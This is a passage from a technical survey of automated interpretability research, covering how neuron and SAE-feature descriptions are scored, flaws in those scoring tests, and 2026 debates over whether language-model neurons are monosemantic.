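Simulation takes a lot of computation because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token, so researchers usually run it on few texts. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced tests that need less computation and measure how well a description distinguishes passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. Their Delphi software and OpenAI's method dominate current practice, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

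The last column of the table shows how closely each score's ranking of descriptions agreed with ratings from people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | What the scorer does | What the test can miss | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at each token | Errors on weak activations, if most active examples are strong ones | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the unit | Which token in the passage is responsible | 0.59 |
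| Fuzzing | Decides whether marked tokens fit the description | Whether the description identifies the right contexts | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Measures how much the description helps a model predict the passage | Good descriptions that the scoring model fails to use | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Turns the description and the passage into lists of numbers and compares them | Patterns of grammar or single words that hardly change a passage's topic | 0.32 |

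The human study covered only 81 descriptions and 700 passages. People could give the top rating on a four-point scale only if they judged that the description accounted for the active tokens. Scorers make a similar judgment in fuzzing, which may partly explain why fuzzing ranked first.

The same description can score very differently on different tests. One latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B was described as activating on verbs that link a subject to more information. This description scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the marked tokens were such verbs, but 0.43 on detection, where guessing would score 0.5, because linking verbs also appear in many passages that do not activate the latent. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because recognising a marked web address is much easier than predicting which part of it activates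 the latent. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

### Choosing the examples

A describer that sees only the strongest activations tends to write a description that is too narrow. For one latent, Paulo and colleagues got a description about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. When they drew the examples from the whole range of activations, the description also covered the latent's responses to "buff" and "Buffy", and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93.

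A wider sample can also hide the pattern. For another latent, the describer produced a description about food and leftovers when given the top examples, and it scored 0.89 on detection. When given examples from the whole range, the describer produced a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54. On average, however, wider samples improved scores, most of all on weak activations.

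The score also depends on which inactive passages the test uses. If a latent responds only to the tight end, a position in American football, the description "American football" will separate its active passages from random text almost perfectly. A harder test uses inactive passages on which a similar latent is active, such as passages about other positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes such passages, draws active examples from every quarter of the activation range, and keeps the articles used for writing descriptions separate from those used for testing. Two language models from different developers each write descriptions, and each tests the other's.

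### Descriptions of what a unit does to the output

All of these tests use the text that activates a unit, so they would miss that the "John" neuron in Llama has the same effect on the next word in both of its unrelated topics. Paulo and colleagues found a similar latent in Gemma that makes the model more likely to produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They propose intervention scoring, which measures whether seeing text the model generates while the latent is artificially active makes the description easier to guess. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test.

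*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) presents two methods for describing features by their effects on the model's output. VocabProj multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token, and gives the describer the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. TokenChange sets the feature to a high value while the model runs on 32 random prompts, and gives the describer the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj needs only one matrix multiplication, but unlike TokenChange, it ignores any effect that passes through later layers.

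One test checks whether a description correctly identifies the inputs that activate a feature. A language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passes if the first five have the higher average activation. Another test checks whether the description correctly identifies the feature's effect on the output. A judge sees three sets of texts, each generated while a different feature was amplified, and picks the set that matches the description. A judge who guessed would be right a third of the time.

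Descriptions written from top inputs did better on the input test, and those from VocabProj did better on the output test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, descriptions from top inputs passed the input test 86% of the time and those from VocabProj 71%. For SAE latents from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge in the output test picked the right set for 49% of descriptions from top inputs and 57% of those from VocabProj. Both tests are lenient, because the input test ignores the size of the difference and the judge's wrong options come from random features.

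Descriptions that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. For example, one feature is active on text about competition in business and finance, and it promotes the idea of war. A reader needs both facts to see that the feature deals with expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Output descriptions also helped find texts that activate some Gemma SAE latents that had seemed dead.

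### A restricted language for descriptions

Prose descriptions can be long and vague, and two latents that do the same thing may get quite different descriptions. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the describer use a small formal language instead. The language has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color". A lexeme matches every form of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring", and a field matches anything in a category, such as "red" and "blue" for colors. The describer can place elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit it to a context. For example, a politician's surname after a title is written `[:field political title:][:field last name:]`.

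These descriptions had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard ways of writing prose descriptions. Their accuracy was broadly similar on SAE latents from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, although statistical tests confirmed this only for some combinations of score and model. A program can also compare descriptions written in this notation, for example to check whether later layers need more complex ones. But the notation removes only some of the vagueness of prose, because a language model is still used to determine what belongs to a field.

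### Agents that test their own descriptions

In the original method, the describer is given its examples once and cannot test its description. OpenAI found in 2023 that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on the activations they produced. More recent systems repeat this process. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) keeps several explanations of an SAE latent and tests them on new text, which helps when the latent responds to more than one pattern.

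*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system released in May. For each hypothesis about a feature, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate it and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them through the model. It then ranks the hypotheses on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and surprisal, and averages the ranks. It finds where the best hypothesis is weakest, writes revised versions, and repeats the process for up to about five rounds. If hypotheses with different meanings end up with similar support, the agent labels the feature polysemantic and reports them all.

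The initial description of one latent in Gemma was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it had missed the main pattern, which was that the text was in informal French. For another latent, "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" still fit about equally well, so the agent reported both.

InterpAgent can also search for features that match a topic. It compares each feature's activations on prompts about the topic with its activations on other prompts, corrects for the large number of comparisons and discards small differences. A language model then screens the candidates and rejects at least 96% of them.

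A refined description ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But up to four refined descriptions competed with each original. With four, a random ranking would put at least one refined description above the original 80% of the time. These win rates therefore don't show that the loop usually corrects a description, though the individual cases show that it can.

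The agent also bases its tests on its hypothesis. Prompts written to fit "informal French" can show that the feature is active on informal French, but they will not reveal an unrelated kind of text that also activates it. To find such text, the agent needs examples from a large body of ordinary text.

*From Input to Output* (2026) extends the loop to a feature's effects on the output. Its agent, DAFI, writes separate hypotheses about what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might be active on "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely", leading the model from cats to affectionate language.

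### Scores that change when the feature does not

A score should depend on the feature and its description. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed other parts of the procedure and measured how much the scores moved. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

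If scores differ between features with a variance of 0.03, and repeated tests of the same feature differ with a variance of 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which van der Ben and colleagues count as good. They treat anything below 0.5 as poor. These are the values for about 250 SAE latents from the small language model Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The body of text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
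| The random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| The wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

Scores can legitimately change between bodies of text, because a latent may behave differently in code and in prose. A new random draw from the same text should make little difference, yet it almost completely changed which latents scored best. With simulation or detection, the top ten latents from two draws overlapped about as much as two random selections would. Average scores were much steadier, so the problem is worst for people who use scores to pick individual latents.

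Fuzzing scores agreed best with people's judgments in Paulo and colleagues' study, which is compatible with the finding here that they changed when only the wording of a description changed. An ICC can be low because the scores are noisy or because all the features have similar scores. In either case, the score is a poor guide to which of these features has the better description.

Together, the choices in the table also affected scores more than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the SAE design for less than 7%. So when separate papers report slightly different description scores for two SAE designs, the difference is weak evidence that one design is better. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check before any such comparison and a list of settings that every paper should report.

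### High scores without reading the description

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, October 30, 2026) reported that the layout of some tests reveals the answers. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with their descriptions, stores fuzzing tests for latents in GPT-2 Small. Each active example is a 17-token passage cut out around the strongest activation, so that activation is almost always on the ninth token. The ninth token is usually marked in these passages but usually not in the inactive ones.

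Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked. Over 500 random latents, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and inactive examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that were given the descriptions. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks in the inactive passages were in random positions instead, the rule would score 0.880. A rule that only counts the marks, regardless of their positions, scored 0.969.

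Other tests have similar flaws. Delphi's current code always marks the same position in inactive passages, which allows a simple rule to score 0.978. For each feature, it also shows the describer 10 of the 50 test passages before the test. In OpenAI's 2023 data, the five texts with the highest activations come first in the file. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five and none elsewhere has an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations.

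A score of 0.838 on such a test is weak evidence that a description is accurate, since a rule can score higher without reading the description. These results do not show that language models exploit the tests' flaws. GPT-4 did not see the order of OpenAI's texts, and the language models rarely followed the position of the marks in the few Neuronpedia items where it suggested the wrong answer (16 for each model). Chen also found no clear evidence that the flaws change which features score best, although this comparison covered only 49 features and one scorer.

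Chen's main fix is to cut passages at random positions, so that the strongest activation can be anywhere. On such passages, the best rule based on position alone scored 0.015 in simulation. A commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, so the descriptions contain information about their features. For fuzzing, the marks in active and inactive passages should follow the same pattern, so that no rule based only on the marks can do better than chance. Chen proved this but did not build such a test. He also recommends reporting every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description.

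### Calibrated concept profiles

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, November 2026) chooses examples differently. The method starts with a named concept and measures how strongly each neuron responds to it, using prompts from a population the researcher specified in advance. It does not write or score descriptions.

For the Python for loop, a program generates three sets of prompts. Set A contains for loops, with everything around them, such as variable names, nesting and length, varying as often as it does in public Python code. Set B contains the word "for" in other roles, such as in a comment or a string. Set C is ordinary code. The reading for each neuron is:

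profile = (mean activation on A − mean activation on B) / spread on C

If a neuron averages 3.5 on A and 0.5 on B, and its usual spread on C is 1.5, its profile is (3.5 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 2. This means it responds two spreads more strongly to the loop than to the word alone. Set B serves the same purpose as the harder inactive passages in a detection test. The researcher measures the spread at similar positions in the code because a neuron's normal activity varies with position in the prompt.

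To measure the effect of the random draw, Wilam generates the A and B prompts twice, with different surroundings, and calculates the distance between the two resulting profiles:

d = √(2(1 − cos))

Here cos is the cosine similarity between the profiles. If cos is 0.98, d is 0.2, and a distance of 0.6 between the profiles of two training checkpoints is three times the noise. The researcher runs nine checks before interpreting a profile. Two determine whether the method can be used at all. The real profile must be clearly larger than the profile obtained after shuffling the labels A and B, and clearly larger than the profile obtained by comparing two halves of the same set. The other seven checks limit the conclusions the researcher can draw. For instance, if longer prompts change the profile, the researcher should not compare prompts of different lengths.

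Wilam applied the method to 188 Python constructs in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code. A researcher could use such a profile to check a description like "for loops", but would have to choose the concept first, which is also the main limitation of probes. The method also requires a list of everything that normally surrounds the concept and how often each item occurs. Python's grammar and public code provide this information for loops, but it would be much harder to compile for a concept such as deception.

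## Reading the network's own neurons

Wilam's profiles measure a model's neurons directly, so researchers do not have to train a second network as a dictionary or allow for its reconstruction error. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic published evidence that the field had given up on neurons too early, at least for modern language models.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

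A simple neuron forms one weighted sum and applies a non-linear function to it. Llama 3, Qwen3 and many other recent language models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron forms two weighted sums of the incoming list x:

gate = g · x

up = u · x

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w

The lists g, u and w belong to the neuron and stay fixed after training. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) is a smooth relative of the ReLU. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron can have a strong activation at all, and the up sum sets the sign. With sums of 3 or −3 for the gate and 2 or −2 for the up sum, the neuron gives these activations:

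| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

The two strong activations belong to the neuron's two poles, which push the model in opposite directions, along w and −w. The texts that activate the two poles can be unrelated, because the gate may open for two different kinds of text. A description that covers both poles can make the neuron look polysemantic.

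The "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the sign matters. According to Shone and Dunlap, its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w. A researcher who looked only at w would get the neuron's effect backwards.

### Circuits built from neurons

In January, Arora and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE latents had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the MLP layer's output, which is added to the residual stream, instead of the activations of its hidden units. Of the two, only the hidden units have a privileged basis. Suppose one neuron is active at strength 2 and its vector w is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The layer's output is then (1, −1, 1, 1), so one active neuron looks like four active units.

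They compared the options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the measure is the difference between its scores for the two verbs. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of sentences to choose a circuit and 40 further pairs to test it. To test a circuit, they replaced every unit outside it with that unit's average activation and calculated:

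faithfulness = (score with the circuit only − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit removed and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the model with nothing kept scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the model without the circuit scores 0.2, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

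Circuits built from hidden-unit activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs. A smaller gap between neurons and SAE latents remained because of the method used to choose units. The standard method, integrated gradients, estimates each unit's importance by averaging gradients at several points between two versions of a sentence. Arora and colleagues replaced it with RelP, which holds the attention patterns and part of each non-linear function fixed so that the model behaves linearly around a single input. RelP needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. RelP closed the gap, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

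The count of 200 includes a neuron twice if it appears at two positions in a sentence, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Further tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the result. However, agreement is a narrow grammatical task, and the experiment measured how few neurons the model needs without testing whether a person can understand them. In a second task, the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Arora and colleagues did find small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps of this task, and changing them changed the model's answer.

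### The V-shape neuron and the case against superposition

A circuit can be small even if each of its neurons has unrelated jobs in other contexts. In his essay of 15 October, Cammarata denies that neurons usually have unrelated jobs. He argues that networks learn by one principle, grouping similar things together. Superposition would be a second principle. Under it, a researcher could learn almost nothing from which things share a neuron, because many other combinations would have worked equally well.

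In 2020 Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the article that made the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 famous. He now rejects that description and says the neuron detects a V shape, which the pointed face of a cat shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face. These cases are better evidence for the V shape than cats and cars are, because the old description would not have predicted them. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this type, each for a pose that dogs, cars and other objects share.

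*Zoom In* also presented a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it acquires offshoots, which acquire offshoots of their own. For example, one neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and finally also "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things.

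The essay's most direct test was to retrain InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later improvements in architecture, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original problem had been a shortage of neurons, this change should not have fixed it. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where large versions had separate neurons for particular cars, but these neurons did not combine unrelated things.

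This is good evidence that InceptionV1 did not need superposition, but weaker evidence about language models. The last layer of an image classifier feeds directly into scores for labelled categories, which may favour readable neurons there. The evidence also doesn't count against the findings from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which clearly use superposition.

By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. This doesn't necessarily mean AlexNet has superposition, because its features may just not line up with its neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. AlexNet may also have the weaknesses that Cammarata attributes to InceptionV1's old architecture.

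In Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), SAEs separated some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret, which bears more directly on the dispute. But SAEs also split features that belong together. If a neuron detects V shapes, an SAE with enough latents could learn one latent for V-shaped faces and another for V-shaped cars, so a successful split doesn't show whether the neuron's meanings were unrelated.

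### Why 1.7% and 90% measure different things

For Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. He has also returned to GPT-2 XL, the model that OpenAI studied in 2023, and Hindustan Times gives his result for a random sample of its neurons. The studies differ in more than their results:

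| | 2023 | 2026, GPT-2 XL | 2026, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | All 307,200 neurons | 500 neurons | Neuron poles |
| Criterion | GPT-4's description captures more than half the variance | One main meaning | One main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from the tools and the criterion. Sampling error, about four percentage points either way for 500 neurons, is too small to explain it. The 2023 criterion was how well a description predicted the strength of every activation, while the new one is whether what the neuron does has one main theme.

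A neuron can satisfy the new criterion and fail the old one even with an ideal description. Suppose a neuron responds only to days of the week, with activations of 10, 2, 1 and 1 on four days and 0 on four other words. The description "days of the week" correctly separates the active tokens from the inactive ones. But if the simulation predicts the same strength for every day, its correlation with the real activations is about 0.55, and it explains only 30% of the variance. thezvi also warns that the move from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A fair comparison would apply the 2023 test to the new descriptions of the 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, using examples that the describer had not seen.

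The 90% figure depends on how many weak activations the auditor includes. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a Titanic neuron that also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. If an auditor counts these as separate functions, the share falls. In small samples that he examined more closely, using strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He calls the audits preliminary and advises against treating any of these numbers as precise.

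### Pruning, modes and tests of descriptions

On 10 November, Goodfire published a companion paper with more formal tests. Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. They set out three ways neurons could have proved useless for interpretation: single neurons might have no identifiable role, they might activate strongly on too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or their descriptions might be too imprecise to predict anything.

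They first set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert blocks to zero on each forward pass, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The model can therefore usually do without a neuron's weak activations, but this doesn't make 92% of the neurons superfluous, because a neuron whose activation is weak on one token may be essential on another. Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile at the positive pole and below its 3rd percentile at the negative one.

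If strong activations contribute most to the network's output, researchers can reasonably describe those first. However, a rise of 2.9% is hard to judge alone. Gao and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4 showed that a model can have a score that looks nearly perfect and still lose most of the benefit of training. The damage from pruning also varies with the task. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their study to restoring the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, in which both sums are negative (the last row of the gate table). Sorting by strength would discard most of these.

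Tigges and colleagues next examined how many functions a neuron has. For a given activation, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later parts of the network use the result. They called this small network around the neuron a subcircuit, and grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Two texts on quite different topics belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same function in both. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main mode is for Colorado, but it has a rare additional mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

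A clustering program will return groups for almost any data, so a small number of modes is not by itself evidence that neurons are special. Tigges and colleagues therefore include random directions as baselines. If random directions gave equally few modes, the result would reflect the clustering procedure.

Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, which they tested in four ways:

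- **Detection:** a judge model reads the description and decides whether a passage activates the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Mode classification:** the judge has to assign activations to the right one of the neuron's modes.
- **Simulation:** a model predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the predictions replace the real values in the network.
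- **Input synthesis:** a model uses the description to write new text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text produced stronger activations than any passage in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation score measures how well a description captures the part of a neuron's activity that affects the rest of the network. Suppose switching a neuron off raises the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be reversed. If the simulated activations reverse 0.00584, the score is 0.00584 / 0.008 = 73%, which is the result Tigges and colleagues report for strong activations. This is a clear advance on the 2023 simulation test, which only compared simulated activations with real ones and did not check whether the differences affected the model's performance.

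The detection result is less impressive than it sounds, because even a description that is far too broad can do well against random text. Rare activations are another problem. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 100 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both active and inactive passages, then among 1,000 passages it will correctly flag about 10 and wrongly flag about 50. Input synthesis, like InterpAgent's prompts, cannot reveal activations that the description leaves out.

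### What a neuron adds: the J-lens

Shone and Dunlap, whose work was part of Anthropic's Fellows programme, approached neurons from the output side. A neuron can add only multiples of w, however varied its inputs are, so they asked what w means to the rest of the model. Their instrument is the J-lens, or Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's interpretability team introduced earlier in 2026. It reads an internal vector by the words that the vector disposes the model to say:

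1. Run the model on a large amount of text. At many token positions, calculate the Jacobian, a table of how much each number near the end of the network would change if each number at the chosen layer changed slightly.
2. Average these tables to obtain a single table, J, for that layer.
3. Multiply the vector by J to estimate its typical effect on the end of the network.
4. Use the model's own output matrix to turn the result into a score for every token, and read the tokens with the highest scores.

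For a neuron, the vector is w at the positive pole and −w at the negative one. Suppose w is (−1, 1) and J has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). At the negative pole the vector is (1, −1), and multiplying it by J gives (2, 0). If the output matrix takes the score for "John" from the first number and the score for "Mary" from the second, the scores are 2 and 0. VocabProj, the method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, skips J and multiplies the vector directly by the output matrix.

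Using this approach on Llama, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This figure is not directly comparable to Cammarata's 90%, because he counted poles by what they do overall, while Shone and Dunlap counted cases by what the neuron adds. For example, the "John" neuron responds to two unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel, but contributes a single concept in each case.

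They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Researchers had thought that representations change so much from layer to layer that each layer needs its own dictionary. If an output means nearly the same thing in every layer, researchers can compare neurons from different layers directly.

Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Earlier researchers took this as a sign that single neurons would be unreadable. Shone and Dunlap agree that facts are spread across many neurons, but they find that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still read how the model recalls it.

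The J-lens has limits that affect the figure of 1%. It translates everything into tokens, so it works better for neurons that promote words than for neurons that, for instance, adjust the model's confidence. It also relies on averaging gradients, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy ones. Their improved version, the J++ lens, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster of activations and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably. A noisy lens could make a neuron's vector look less coherent than it is, but it could also hide a second concept.

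### What counts as one meaning

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* distinguishes five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning: it is active on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron has one effect that can be described briefly, but its inputs are not coherent, and it would be a poor detector of either the software or the Gospel.

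This explains much of the disagreement over Cammarata's 90%. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata replies that the exact number matters little and that the important question is why things share a neuron. A researcher can learn how they are connected only if they share it because the network treats them as similar, rather than arbitrarily.

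Both positions are reasonable because they suit different uses. Someone who wants to understand how a network developed gains a lot from knowing that "iy" led to "do it yourself". Someone who uses the same neuron to find texts about home repairs will get false alarms from words containing "iy", and knowing the history will not prevent them. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what the neuron adds more than what activates it, which favours the approach of Tigges and colleagues and of Shone and Dunlap.

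Searching for a common theme until one turns up is also risky, because a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two texts. "Pointed things" is already a loose category. thezvi quotes Cammarata on a neuron that was active on "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". That explanation is convincing because it is specific and anyone can check it. The safeguard against spurious themes is to state the theme first and then test it on new inputs, including near misses.

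A related objection is that many good examples do not replace a rigorous evaluation. Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that even descriptions with very high scores often failed on new sentences. The companion paper partly answers this objection with large-scale tests and interventions, but its published detection figure comes from the easier comparison with random text, and the same company produced both the hypothesis and the tests. Arora and colleagues' result was peer reviewed at the machine-learning conference ICML, but it concerns the size of circuits, not whether neurons have one meaning.

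Another weakness is that explanations of neurons can change with the dataset, as they did in work from 2021 that Shone and Dunlap cite. For example, a neuron that responds to a certain sentence structure might seem to detect legal language if only the legal texts in the dataset have that structure. The vector w partly avoids this problem, because it is part of the weights and does not depend on any dataset. But the J-lens reading of w does depend on the choice of texts, because J is an average over particular texts, and so does any account of when the neuron is active.

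### From single neurons to groups

Even a perfect description of every neuron might not explain what a network does. Someone who knew that certain units in the modular-addition network represent cosines and sines would still have to discover that the network combines them to add angles. On this view, the circuit needs explaining, rather than the unit. Nanda's worry about harmful combinations, which Hindustan Times illustrates with a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks, is also that descriptions of single neurons can miss what they do together.

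Cammarata expects combinations to become easier to understand as researchers describe more of the network, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours can be doing. He compares this to a crossword. He suggests that, for the same reason, explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the part that deals with deception. He calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative.

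Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, looked for such combinations in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding beforehand what they should do. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated every neuron's influence on the next token:

influence = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. If h is 3 and the log-probability changes by 0.2 for each unit of h, the influence is 0.6. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together far more often than expected by chance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

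They then tested the communities on new prompts. The model's prediction had to change substantially when they removed a community, and stay nearly the same when they kept the community but removed almost all the other MLP neurons in the same layers. To check that those layers mattered at all, they also required the prediction to change when they removed the community along with those other neurons.

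One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the prediction by a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed it very little. When Shilov and colleagues kept the six, plus four neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers, the divergence was only 0.053. Other communities complete LaTeX commands, copy a filename from earlier in the text, or multiply numbers.

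The method found thousands of communities, but they cover a small part of what the model does. Communities limited to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The share fell to 3.3% when a community had to explain twelve layers. Common phrases made up the largest class, and only 3.7% of the classified communities dealt with retrieval and computation, the kind of processing a safety researcher would most want to understand.

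Some of the remaining prompts may depend on small groups that the method missed. The method considers only the last token of each prompt, so it cannot trace a computation that begins at an earlier word. At each level of detail, it also assigns each neuron to only one community, although a neuron may belong to several. Shilov and colleagues found that the communities depend on the texts used to build the graph, so the dataset problem also affects groups.

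The experiments also show that testing neurons one at a time can hide their importance. In the "an" community, removing any single neuron left the average divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, almost the same as with all six in place, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. This kind of redundancy could be one reason why Huang and colleagues found no causal role for the single neurons they tested. In the community that copies words from earlier text, however, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

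Shilov and colleagues learned how the six neurons divide their function by testing all 64 combinations of keeping or removing them. A community of 128 neurons, the largest they allowed, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, too many to test exhaustively.

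## Splitting the weights, and describing activations in sentences

Shilov and colleagues' communities, SAE latents and single neurons are all units of a network, distinguished by how active they are on particular texts. Parameter decomposition instead splits the network's weights into simple parts. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns a whole activation into a few sentences, without dividing it into units.

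### Why start from the weights

An activation depends on both the input and the weights, so a pattern in a set of activations may come from the text rather than the network's computation. For example, a layer might only rotate its input, turning every pair (a, b) into (−b, a). If the inputs form clusters for cats, dogs and horses, so do the outputs. An SAE may then learn a latent for each animal, and a larger SAE may learn one for each breed, even though the layer does the same thing to every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* makes this argument about transcoders, which can keep reducing their loss on such a layer by adding ever narrower latents.

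A network's weights are the same for every input. Parameter decomposition treats them as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, which are lists of the same length that add up to the original. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The relevant weights may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but a single component could contain them all. Removing that component should affect the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

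The components must add up to the original weights, few of them should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible.

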